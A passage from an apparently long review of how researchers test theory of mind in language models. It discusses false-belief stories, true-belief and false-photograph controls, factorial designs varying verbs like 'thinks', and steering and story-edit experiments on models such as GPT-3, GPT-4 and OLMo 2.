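Kosinski argues that a superficial pattern is unlikely to produce the right answers to all eight stories. This is reasonable, but it depends on how varied the stories are. A rule based on two keywords can predict where John will look in all eight versions of the cat story. It chooses the end location if the story contains "tells" or lacks "away", and the start location otherwise. A model would need a rule that also worked for 19 other transfer tasks with different plots, which is much less likely. In *Do large language models have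 a theory of mind?*, a letter responding to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that his study has controls for simple heuristics, but ask for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning.

Kosinski also found that the models' scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98. He suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, explains both. A general ability to follow short stories would produce the same correlation, especially in a sample of models ranging from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

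### Scoring stories in pairs

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* introduced BigToM, a benchmark built around matched pairs. Its designers wrote a template that links what a character sees, believes, wants and does. GPT-4 filled it in 200 times, writing one sentence for each part, and the designers combined the sentences into 25 versions of each story, for a total of 5,000 items.

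In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. In another control, a musician starts playing and nobody touches the milk. Noor should still believe the pitcher contains oat milk, whether or not she notices the music. This control detects a model that changes its answer whenever something new happens.

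BigToM gives credit for a false-belief answer only if the model also answers the true-belief version correctly. In one story, the oat milk in Noor's pitcher is swapped for another milk. A model that failed to register the swap would answer that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, whether or not she saw the swap. That answer is correct only if she didn't see it, so the model would get no credit.

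GPT-4 got both versions right in 97% of pairs when it had to infer Noor's belief from what she saw, and in 79% when it had to predict what she would do. It did much worse at inferring her belief from her actions. In this task, Noor presumably knows about the swap if she goes back to the fridge for oat milk, and presumably doesn't if she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher. GPT-4 got 86% of the true-belief versions right and 53% of the false-belief versions, but got both right in only 40% of pairs.

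These three figures determine how often the model got just one version right. The designers also ran the test with an added sentence stating what Noor believed at the start, and the same calculation works there.

| GPT-4, inferring the belief from the action | Starting belief not stated | Starting belief stated |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 40% | 40% |
| Only the true-belief version right | 46% | 22% |
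| Only the false-belief version right | 13% | 37% |
| Neither right | 1% | 1% |

There are only two possible answers, so a model that gets just one version right has given the same answer to both. GPT-4 did this in 59% of pairs, with or without the extra sentence, so in those pairs its answer did not depend on what the character did. Without the extra sentence, the repeated answer was usually what was really in the pitcher (or the equivalent in other stories). With it, the repeated answer was more often the belief stated in the story. The separate scores of 86% and 53% suggest that GPT-4 finds false beliefs harder, but they don't show how often it gave the same answer to both versions despite the one sentence that differed.

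People found this inference difficult too, with 82% correct on true-belief versions and 72% on false-belief versions. Noor might go back to the fridge for some other reason, so the right answer is less certain than in the other conditions.

### Controls for ignorance

Strachan and colleagues' most surprising result came from a test of faux pas, remarks that hurt someone because the speaker does not know an important fact. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, made no errors in 14 of its 15 runs and outperformed the human participants. GPT-4 did worse than people, although it did better than LLaMA2-70B on most other tests.

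GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seldom claimed that the speaker knew. They usually replied that the story did not give enough information to tell. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked instead whether the speaker more likely knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which suggests that its earlier replies reflected caution about committing to an answer.

In both forms of the test, the speaker in a faux pas story never knows the crucial fact, so a model that assumes everybody is ignorant gets full marks. To separate this assumption from mindreading, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three endings each. In one story, Michael, who was shy and wrote poetry at school, meets his old classmate Amanda at a reunion.

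- In the faux pas version, she describes an awkward boy who wrote poetry and hopes that he won't come.
- In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is.
- In the knowledge-implied version, she asks whether he still writes poetry.

A reader who uses Amanda's words to work out what she knows should say she probably does not recognise Michael in the first version and probably does in the last. The neutral version gives no evidence either way and is meant to measure what a model assumes by default.

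The 900 human participants followed this pattern, and so did GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 expressed uncertainty in 42 of its 90 answers to the neutral versions, where uncertainty is appropriate. LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, but its answers did not differ significantly between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions. For every story, it also answered that somebody had said something offensive, even when Amanda only asked for the bar. Strachan and colleagues conclude that LLaMA2-70B's lead on the original test was illusory and may reflect a bias towards attributing ignorance.

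That conclusion is fair for the original test, although LLaMA2-70B's bias was not total, since a faux pas did shift its answers. The evidence that it ignored signs of knowledge is also weaker than the lack of a difference suggests. Strachan and colleagues' comparison only slightly favoured "no difference" over "some difference", with a Bayes factor of 0.56, where 1 would favour neither.

A model can also answer correctly in unexpected-transfer stories by reasoning only about ignorance. It might register that Nadia did not see Tom move the book, conclude that she does not know where it is, and assume that people who don't know look in the wrong place. With only two containers, the wrong place is the box, so the model answers correctly without representing Nadia as thinking that the book is there.

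A third container can distinguish the two. If there is also an empty drawer, a character who merely goes wrong could look in the box or the drawer, while one who believes that the book is in the box will look there. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* describes conflicting results from this design. Four- and five-year-olds failed it in one study but did well in a replication. According to the replication paper, the earlier study may have confused children by asking three yes-or-no questions instead of one open question.

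### Outdated photographs

A false belief like the one in John's story is an outdated record. A model might track outdated records well in general, without treating beliefs as special. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced a control for this in 1990, in which the outdated record is a photograph. A camera photographs an object, someone moves the object, and the question is where the object is in the photograph.

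For Nadia's book, the full design has four stories:

| | Before Tom moves the book | After Tom moves the book |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia looks into the room, then leaves. Where does she think the book is? | box | basket |
| A camera photographs the room. Where is the book in the photograph? | box | basket |

The right-hand column is necessary because the start location is the correct answer both for a photograph taken before the move and for a false-belief story. A model that always named the start location would pass both, so the photograph question would not detect that heuristic.

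If a model gets the photograph stories right and the belief stories wrong, it can follow the plot and keep track of where the book used to be, so a lack of those abilities doesn't explain its errors. The opposite result could mean that the model has a special competence with beliefs, or only that it was trained on many more stories about Sally and Anne than about outdated photographs. A model that does equally well on both may still be mindreading, since keeping a separate record for each character is a large part of understanding a belief story. But its score on the belief stories would not be evidence of an ability that applies only to minds.

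A photograph is also an imperfect match for a false belief, because it correctly shows where the book was, while Nadia is wrong about where it is now. A misleading label is a closer match because it misdescribes the present. Kosinski's popcorn stories already contain one, so a researcher could easily add the prompt "The label on the bag reads". The right completion is "chocolate" whether or not Sam looks inside, but the right answer about her belief changes if she looks. A model that had merely learned to repeat the label would answer "chocolate" to all of these prompts.

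Researchers have used the photograph control to look for units in a language model that respond to beliefs. The method comes from brain imaging, where scientists compare activity during false-belief stories with activity during false-photograph stories. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) applied it to language models with ten stories of each kind. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection, for which GPT-5 wrote 100 new stories per condition. Comparing a model's answers about photographs with its answers about beliefs is a separate test, and needs stories as closely matched as the four in the table.

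### When the true-belief question seems pointless

True-belief controls began as an easy check that young children could follow the story. Children under four usually pass them and fail false-belief tests. But from about four, when children begin to pass false-belief tests, many start to fail the true-belief version. They say that a character who watched someone move an object will look for it in the old place. Most don't pass both tests until they are about eight to ten.

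One explanation is that these children use the ignorance rule described above, which psychologists call perceptual access reasoning. Under this rule, a person who can see something knows about it and acts correctly, while a person who cannot see it does not know and acts wrongly. In a typical control, the character watches the move, leaves and comes back. She cannot see inside the closed box when she returns, so a child who uses the rule concludes that she does not know where the object is and will go to the wrong place.

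The other explanation is that the question sounds like a trick. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks ...*, point out that people seldom ask what somebody believes unless that person might be mistaken. When everyone has watched the object move, a child may assume she has missed something and look for a less obvious answer. In earlier experiments, children did well when the experimenter called the question a "baby question" or when the test used no words. They also did much better on true-belief questions asked before the false-belief ones.

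Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations against each other with 165 children aged four to seven. They varied two things independently. They tried to make perceptual access reasoning more or less likely by changing whether the character left after watching the move, whether the experimenter reminded the child that she had seen it, and whether the question asked where she would look "first". They tried to make the question less pointless by adding a second character who had missed the move and asking about both characters.

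The main analysis covered the 117 children who had passed an ordinary false-belief test. With the standard story and question, they got only 20% of the true-belief trials right. They did better than chance in each of the other three conditions, so both kinds of change helped.

The most informative condition had two characters but kept everything that should trigger perceptual access reasoning. A child using that rule should get the false-belief question right and the true-belief question wrong. Most children got both right. William Fabricius, a leading proponent of perceptual access reasoning, replied in a commentary that the older children accounted for this result, because those aged about four and a half did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko respond in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) that he included children who had failed the ordinary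 false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right.

This favours the trick-question explanation, but not conclusively. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge that their preregistration did not set out this analysis clearly enough, so it counts as exploratory. There were also only 117 children, or about 30 per condition, spread across four years of age. Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children may understand beliefs and still sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

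These results complicate Kosinski's comparison between GPT-4 and six-year-olds. The children's figure came from an analysis of 178 false-belief studies, while GPT-4 also had to pass three true-belief controls per task. In Kosinski's present-protagonist story, John watches the move, leaves and comes back, a sequence that many children of that age get wrong. Six-year-olds might score well below 75% if they had to pass the same controls.

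A language model could fail a true-belief control for a similar reason. In its training text, a question about where a character will look probably follows a false-belief story more often than a story in which nothing is hidden. The question alone could then push the model towards the old location, even if it had tracked what the character saw. The word "first" may add to this effect because it suggests that the first search will fail. Tsvilodub and colleagues use it in a sample false-belief item, which ends "Tom will first look for his keys in the". If an item contains the word, its control should contain it too.

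Schidelko and Rakoczy's two-character design is a good remedy for models too. Suppose Nadia and Omar both see the book in the box, Omar goes out to the garden, and Tom moves the book to the basket while Nadia watches. The researcher asks in separate sessions where Nadia will look and where Omar will look. Neither question is pointless, because Omar is mistaken. The design is also a stronger control than two separate stories, because both questions follow exactly the same text. A rule that uses only the story, such as naming the start location or reacting to the word "garden", gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets one wrong. To get both right, a model has to connect the absence with Omar. It can still do this with the absence rule, so the researcher also needs a version in which Omar learns of the move while he is outside. A second character also gives the model more to keep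 track of, which could cause it to fail.

Another way to avoid pointless questions is to use games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play repeated games against a computer opponent. In one game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The study adds no new true-belief results, but it tests explicit alternatives to mentalizing by comparing how well different programs fit the players' choices. One program learns which choices have been rewarded and does not represent the opponent. Others predict the opponent's next move, or also predict how the opponent will react to the player. Sohail and colleagues report signs of mentalizing in both people and models, with large differences between models.

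A high payoff in such a game is not enough to show mindreading. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2 points per round with an ordinary prompt. When it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it averaged 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance.

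## Separating what a character saw from how the story is worded

It is hard to change what a character knows without also changing how the story reads. A model may even respond differently to two final sentences that have the same right answer, such as "John thinks the cat is in the" and "John goes to get the cat from the". A factorial design varies the facts and the wording independently and uses every combination, so researchers can measure the effect of each factor while the others balance out.

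### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, wrote 12 unexpected-transfer scenarios and varied four features of each:

- whether the main character sees the object move;
- whether the final sentence says what the character "thinks" or uses an action verb;
- whether the story mentions the start or the end location first;
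- whether it mentions the start or the end location last.

Each feature has two settings, which gives 16 versions of each scenario and 192 passages in all. Every passage mentions each location exactly twice, so a model can't find the answer by counting mentions.

In one story, Sean leaves a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Here are four versions of the story, slightly shortened, with the right answers.

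| | Sean sees the move | Sean misses the move |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Sean puts his book in the box and takes a sweater from the basket. Anna comes in. Sean watches her move the book from the box to the basket. He goes to the kitchen for some food, then comes back to read. | Sean puts his book in the box and takes a sweater from the basket. Anna comes in. Sean goes to the kitchen for some food. While he is away, she moves the book from the box to the basket. He comes back to read. |
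| "Sean thinks the book is in the" | basket | box |
| "Sean goes to get the book from the" | basket | box |

Comparing the two columns isolates the effect of what Sean saw. He goes to the kitchen in both stories, so a model that responds only to the trip will give the same answer to both. Comparing the two bottom rows isolates the effect of the final sentence, because the story above it stays the same.

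The other two features change the order in which the passage mentions the locations. If Sean takes the sweater from the basket before he puts the book in the box, the end location comes first. If Anna moves the book "to the basket from the box", the start location comes last. Neither change affects what Sean knows, so a model that follows the recency rule gets half the passages right in every condition.

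The design also exposes a rule about the final verb: name the start location after "thinks" and the end location after an action verb.

| How the answers arise | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action verb | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the character's belief, without error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always the start location | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
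| Always the end location | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The verb rule | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Averaged over the two verbs, the verb rule scores 50% on both false-belief and true-belief stories, the same as random guessing. To detect the rule, the researcher therefore needs a separate score for each of the four combinations of verb and story type.

The design separates what Sean saw from the order of the locations and from the final verb, but not from the phrases that describe whether he was looking. In his scenario, only the true-belief story contains "watches" and only the false-belief story contains "away", so a model could get all 16 versions right by detecting either word.

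### GPT-3 and 613 readers

Trott and colleagues tested the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 and calculated its log odds for every passage. The model gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. Its log odds favoured the start location more when the character had missed the move, even after the analysis controlled for the three wording features.

The last-mentioned location had no significant effect, so the recency rule does not explain GPT-3's score. GPT-3 did favour the start location more when the story mentioned it first. The verb had more than twice as large an effect, with "thinks" shifting GPT-3 towards the start location and the action verb shifting it towards the end location.

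For comparison, 1,156 people recruited online each read one passage and completed its last sentence. The 613 whose answers counted were right 82.7% of the time. Most of the others had failed a check that asked where the object was at the beginning and end of the story. These exclusions put people ahead of GPT-3. With nobody excluded, people scored 55.8%. Dropping only the replies that named neither location raises this to 73.1%, still slightly below GPT-3.

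Trott and colleagues defend the exclusions on the grounds that 75% of the wrong answers to the check named neither location, which suggests that those participants weren't reading. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to measure what attentive people can do. But GPT-3 also failed the check on 14% of the passages, and its 74.5% accuracy includes those passages. A fairer comparison would apply the same filter to GPT-3 and the human participants.

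### Forty-one open-weight models

Results from a single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, are a weak basis for general claims. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* therefore repeats the experiment with 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. Anyone can download these models and read their probabilities directly.

Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive to the character's knowledge, meaning that their log odds differed reliably between true-belief and false-belief passages, in the right direction, after correction for 41 tests. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5% accuracy, the same as GPT-3 and below the 82.7% for people. The average was 56.4%, not far above guessing.

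Sensitivity is a weaker achievement than accuracy. If a model's log odds are always close to 3 when Sean misses the move and close to 1 when he sees it, the model is clearly sensitive to what he saw. But both values are above 0, so it names the start location every time and scores 50%. A model can also score somewhat above 50% while its log odds vary too much between scenarios for the difference to count as reliable.

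Model size was the only property that predicted accuracy. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average, although OLMo 2 13B beat the larger OLMo 2 32B. After controlling for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction training, which teaches a model to respond to requests, made a significant difference.

The researchers also checked whether unfinished sentences put instruction-trained models at a disadvantage. When they rephrased the passages as questions, these models' average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best ones did not improve. Seven more models, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, with accuracy from 57.8% to 73.4%.

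None of these is a frontier model of 2026. The study left out the strongest closed models because their developers disclose too little about their training, and it acknowledges that such models would plausibly do better. Its results show how several families of open models handle these passages, but they do not set a limit on what language models can do.

### Explaining away the human effect

Both studies also use the models to study people. Some psychologists think that children learn to reason about beliefs partly from language, for instance by hearing verbs such as "know" and "believe". A language model learns from text, so its probabilities estimate what can be learned from text alone. If those probabilities fully account for the effect of a character's knowledge on people's answers, then exposure to language could in principle be enough to produce that effect.

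The test compares two regressions. The first uses the model's log odds $L$ and the three wording features to predict whether a person will name the start location. The wording features are the verb $V$, the first-mentioned location $F$ and the last-mentioned location $R$.

$$\log\frac{P(\text{start})}{P(\text{end})} = a + b_1L + b_2V + b_3F + b_4R$$

The second regression adds a term $b_5K$, where $K$ records whether the character saw the move. Both regressions also allow for differences between individual items. If the model's log odds already contain everything about the character's knowledge that affects people's answers, adding $K$ should not improve the fit, and the log odds have "explained away" the human effect. If the fit improves, people's answers depend on the character's knowledge in a way that the log odds don't capture.

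Adding $K$ improved the fit for GPT-3, each of the 41 open-weight models and the seven additional ones. Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) show the size of the gap more clearly in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. They reanalysed the GPT-3 data to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers across passages each set of predictors explains.

| Predictors | Variation explained |
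|---|---|
| Wording features only | about 3% |
| Wording features and GPT-3's log odds | about 33% |
| Wording features and the character's knowledge | 65.5% |
| All of them | about 66% |

GPT-3's log odds explain about half as much about people's responses as the character's knowledge does, and almost nothing that the character's knowledge doesn't already explain. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics partly, but not fully, account for how people respond to beliefs in these stories.

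Explaining away the whole effect may be too much to expect, because a model's probabilities also reflect how common a word is and how typical a phrase sounds. Trott and colleagues reply that these influences matter only if they vary systematically with what the character knows, but they can matter even when they don't. Suppose a model tracks Sean's belief perfectly but also strongly favors the word "box" in some scenarios and "basket" in others. These preferences are unrelated to what Sean saw, but they make $L$ a noisy measure of his belief, while $K$ remains an exact one. Adding $K$ would then improve the fit even though the model had tracked the belief.

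Their other reply is stronger, because some effects do disappear in this test. A brain response called the N400 varies with how predictable people find a word, and word probabilities from three language models fully accounted for that relationship. Noise therefore does not always make the method fail, although it could still partly explain the result on beliefs.

The negative result is more telling because GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion words, while a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 30 to 110 million. If text alone were enough, GPT-3 should have had enough of it. However, the version tested, text-davinci-002, had also gone through instruction training, so this was not quite a pure test of text. Trott and colleagues now recommend models without such training. The untuned version of GPT-3 scored only 60.4%. The untuned version of OLMo 2 13B reached 74.5%, but it also did not fully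 account for the human effect.

This test concerns where the human ability could come from, and its result gives little evidence about whether a model reads minds. A short program could assign high log odds to the start location whenever a passage contains "away", and low log odds otherwise. On stories like Sean's, its output would match $K$ exactly, so it would completely explain away the human effect without representing anyone's belief. A model that did represent beliefs but made unrelated errors on a quarter of the passages would fail.

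### The pull of "thinks"

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports that people share GPT-3's bias towards the start location after "thinks". The odds that a person named the start location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after the action verb. Most of the 41 models showed the same bias, and the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

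The effect of the character's knowledge, by contrast, was larger in people than in any model. *Language Statistics* offers an explanation. A model can learn from word patterns that "thinks" often goes with mistaken beliefs. But to work out what Sean saw, it may have to represent the whole situation, which is probably harder to learn from text.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. They report that the verb "thinks" made the models more accurate on false-belief passages and less accurate on true-belief ones, while the action verb had the opposite effect.

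The verb "thinks" moves the model's answers towards the start location in both kinds of story. This raises accuracy on false-belief stories, where the start location is correct, and lowers it on true-belief stories, where it is wrong. So the verb seems to have opposite effects only when the researcher scores the answers as right or wrong. It helps to convert accuracy back into the share of passages in which the model chose the start location.

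With "thinks", OLMo 2 13B got 93.8% of the false-belief passages right but only 18.8% of the true-belief ones. Since there are only two possible answers, this means it chose the start location in 93.8% of passages when the character had missed the move and in 81.2% when the character had seen it. The character's knowledge changed the answer by only about 13 percentage points, or six passages out of 48. Judged by its false-belief score alone, the model would seem nearly perfect at mindreading.

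The same calculation works for all four sizes of OLMo 2. The figures come from the end of pre-training, when a model has learned to predict text but has had no instruction training. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, that the character's knowledge makes.

| OLMo 2 chose the start location | Action verb: false belief | Action verb: true belief | Gap | "Thinks": false belief | "Thinks": true belief | Gap |
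|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.0% | 22.9% | 2.1 | 29.2% | 25.0% | 4.2 |
| 7B | 4.2% | 0% | 4.2 | 56.2% | 31.2% | 25.0 |
| 13B | 54.2% | 10.4% | 43.8 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 12.6 |
| 32B | 83.3% | 25.0% | 58.3 | 97.9% | 64.6% | 33.3 |

One sentence in the paper claims that "thinks" hurts performance on false belief, but its own figures show an improvement at every size.

Neither model follows one fixed rule, so a researcher could reach opposite conclusions about either one depending on the verb. With the action verb, the 7B model almost always names the end location, as the reality rule predicts. With "thinks", its answers depend partly on what the character saw. The 13B model looks close to the always-start rule with "thinks" but distinguishes the two kinds of story fairly well with the action verb.

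The 13B model's overall accuracy in this table works out to 64.1%, about ten points below the figure *Language Statistics* reports for OLMo 2 13B. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the studies calculated word probabilities differently and the released model had been through a further stage of training. The gap is still a reason not to make much of small differences in accuracy.

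### Size and further training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that larger models did better on false belief but worse on true belief. The larger OLMo 2 models seem better at telling the stories apart, but they also seem to lean more towards the start location, which lowers their true-belief scores. Averaged over both verbs, the gap due to the character's knowledge rises from 3 points in the smallest model to 15, 28 and 46 in the larger ones. The share of start answers rises from about a quarter in the two smallest models to 60% in the 13B model and 68% in the 32B one. True-belief scores that fall with size therefore don't prove that larger models are worse at following what a character knows.

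Instruction training made the models more accurate overall and reduced the crossover, mainly by improving their answers to false-belief passages with the action verb. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, also raised overall accuracy but made the crossover stronger. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training specialises models in false-belief stories with an explicit "thinks" and weakens their performance on the other versions.

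That conclusion needs some caution because only two of the six model families included versions with reasoning training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also scored every model by the probability of the next word, so a reasoning model had to complete the sentence without first writing out its reasoning, as it had learned to do. The result may reflect this test method more than how such models perform in ordinary use.

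The crossover had already developed during pre-training, so instruction training cannot be its source. Direct memorisation is also unlikely in OLMo 2, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the parts of its training data most likely to contain the passages and found none. But they searched only for these particular passages, and the training data could still contain many stories like Sally and Anne's. A model could learn from those stories that "thinks" usually introduces a false belief.

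### Whether "thinks" is a fair hint

There is a good case that the models are responding reasonably to the word "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or knows that Alex is wrong, a suggestion linguists call an anti-presupposition. A reader who sees "Sean thinks the book is in the" may reasonably suspect that Sean has made a mistake, just as children seem to suspect a trick when an experimenter asks them an obvious question. Kouwenhoven and colleagues accept this and do not treat the crossover as proof that the models lack theory of mind.

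The reply explains why answers shift towards the start location, but it does not justify every wrong answer. The true-belief story states that Sean watched Anna move the book, and a mild hint in the last sentence should not override that. People were misled far less often than OLMo 2 13B. They scored 82.7% overall. True-belief passages with "thinks" make up a quarter of the set, so if people had got only 18.8% of those right, they would have scored 79.7% even with perfect answers to everything else.

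It is also possible to check whether the verb acts only as a hint. If the story and the verb are independent pieces of evidence, their contributions to the log odds add up:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})} = S + H$$

Here $S$ is the evidence from the story and $H$ is the evidence from the verb. Changing the verb changes $H$ by the same amount in both kinds of story, so the difference between true belief and false belief should stay the same. But Trott and colleagues found that in GPT-3, the character's knowledge had a significantly smaller effect on the log odds with "thinks" than with the action verb. The verb apparently added a hint and also reduced the effect of what the character had seen.

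The evidence from OLMo 2 is less clear. A model that already names the start location 94% of the time has little room to go higher, so odds are a better guide than percentages. With the action verb, the 13B model's odds of choosing the start location were about 10 times as high after a false-belief story as after a true-belief one, but with "thinks" they were only 3.5 times as high. For the 32B model, the ratio was 15 with the action verb and 26 with "thinks". These ratios depend on very few passages, since the 32B model made just one error on false belief with "thinks". It is quite possible that the 32B model tracks what the character saw equally well with both verbs and just has a bias towards the start location after "thinks".

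The action-verb sentence, "Sean goes to get the book from the", may hint at the book's real location, because nobody can get a book from a place where it isn't. Some of the apparent effect of "thinks" in favour of the start location could therefore come from the action-verb sentence favouring the end location. "Sean looks for the book in the" would be a more neutral comparison, because people can look in a place where the book isn't.

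Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that two verbs are too few and suggest adding others, such as "believe" and "assume". "Know" would leave the sentence with no correct ending, because if Sean missed the move, he knows neither that the book is in the box nor that it is in the basket.

A researcher could also keep the verb and change the person. After either version of the story, "Anna thinks the book is in the" should end with "basket", because Anna put it there. A model that answers "box" for Anna is responding to the verb regardless of whose belief is in question. A model that answers "basket" for Anna but "box" for Sean, even when Sean watched the move, has at least connected the answer to a particular character, though it is still wrong about Sean.

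### Adding and removing a "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tried to produce the verb's effect without changing any words, using a method called steering. They chose OLMo 2 7B Instruct because the verb made such a large difference to its answers. As a model reads, each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of passages that differed only in the final sentence, recorded these numbers at the last word, and subtracted the numbers for the action-verb version from those for the "thinks" version. They called the result a "think" vector, $v$.

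They then gave the model a passage and changed its internal state $h$ partway through the calculation:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Steering with $\lambda = 1$ adds the "think" vector, and steering with $\lambda = -1$ subtracts it. Each scenario's vector comes from the other 11 scenarios, so it cannot contain information about the containers in the story being tested. Steering worked best in layers 10 to 12.

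| Passage | Adding the vector | Subtracting the vector |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action verb | accuracy rises | accuracy falls |
| False belief, "thinks" | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| True belief, action verb | accuracy falls | accuracy rises |
| True belief, "thinks" | little change | accuracy rises |

Most of the table would be explained if adding the vector pushes answers towards the start location and subtracting it pushes them towards the end location. The clearest exception is the false-belief passages with "thinks", where adding the vector should have favoured the right answer but made the model worse. Accuracy there was already close to its maximum, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that adding "thinks" a second time merely disrupted the model.

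The experiment shows that the internal difference between the two sentences helps cause the difference in the answers. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't establish what the vector represents. The vector might encode the idea that a belief may be mistaken, merely a tendency to name the object's original location, or the different grammar of the two sentences. Unlike activation patching, which copies the model's internal state from one story into another, this experiment did not transfer any information about what a particular character had seen.

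A factual question would help to decide between these readings. The researcher could add the vector while the model completes "The book is really in the". If the answer stays "basket", the vector's effect is more specific to questions about what someone thinks. If it changes to "box", the vector pushes answers towards the start location in general. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose factual questions as a further check on steering but have not yet run them.

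## Changing a character's access to the facts, and diagnosing failures

In Kosinski's cat story, John looks in the wrong place because he was away when Mark moved the cat. A researcher can leave the story almost unchanged, including John's absence, but give him another way to learn where the cat is, such as a transparent box or a phone call from Mark. This edit changes John's access to the facts and reverses the right answer, but the story still looks like a standard false-belief item. A model that relies on that resemblance will give the old answer.

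### Eight edits to two stories

Ullman tried this in February 2023 on two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed, the cat and the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate". He wrote four new versions of the popcorn story:

- The bag is made of transparent plastic.
- Sam cannot read.
- A friend tells Sam beforehand that the bag has popcorn in it and that she should ignore the label. Sam believes the friend.
- Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself.

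He also wrote four versions of the cat story:

- The containers are a glass chest and a transparent plastic box.
- The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room when he comes back.
- Mark phones John to tell him that he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him.
- John and Mark come back together, and the question is about Mark, who moved the cat.

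For each version, GPT-3.5 completed one sentence about what the character believes and another about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer, which is "chocolate" or the cat's first location.

| Edit | Belief sentence | Other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| Trusted friend | 97% | 81% |
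| Sam filled the bag | 87% | 63% |
| Transparent containers | 94% | 90% |
| Cat on the containers | 97% | 74% |
| Phone call | 97% | 94% |
| Question about Mark | 99% | 54% |

The old answer was the more likely one in 15 of the 16 cases. In all four cat stories, it was also more likely after "thinks" than after "will look for", which fits the effect of "thinks" that Trott and colleagues measured in an earlier GPT-3 model.

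These edits detect a model that repeats the label or always names the start location, but a model that follows the reality rule still answers every edited story correctly except the one in which Sam cannot read. Researchers therefore have to run each edit together with the original story, which a model following the reality rule gets wrong.

Some of the edits have flaws. If Sam can neither read the label nor see inside, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so the sentence has no clearly right ending. All four cat stories also keep the original line saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. After the phone call, that line conflicts with the rest of the story. In the last version it applies to Mark too, although he moved the cat himself. A careful reader might take the line as a reason to choose the old location.

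The trusted-friend and self-filled-bag versions are cleaner tests because neither contains that line or requires knowledge of materials. The friend version even includes a statement that Sam believes what she heard, yet GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 97% probability.

The lowest figure in the table is sensitive to formatting. Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 also preferred "chocolate" when completing "She loves eating" for the transparent bag. He later traced this to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which had raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36% to 53%. An added sentence might likewise change the answer for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A good check is to add a sentence of the same form that leaves the belief false, such as "The bag is made of opaque plastic, so you cannot see what is inside". The right answer is then "chocolate" again, and only the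 comparison between the transparent and opaque versions measures the effect of access.

### Kosinski's reply and a larger test

Kosinski objects that Ullman picked two of Kosinski's 40 tasks and reported eight versions that a model got wrong. He compares the tasks a model can't solve to white swans and the tasks it can solve to black ones. Finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones or show the proportion of each. He adds that even a well-designed study cannot prove that a model lacks theory of mind, because failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent.

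Later in 2023, Shapira and colleagues partly supplied the missing proportion in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by applying Ullman's kinds of edit systematically to Kosinski's stories. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) report the result for transparent containers, which was 18.8% correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Choosing at random between the contents and the label would give 50%, so the models were following the label rather than guessing.

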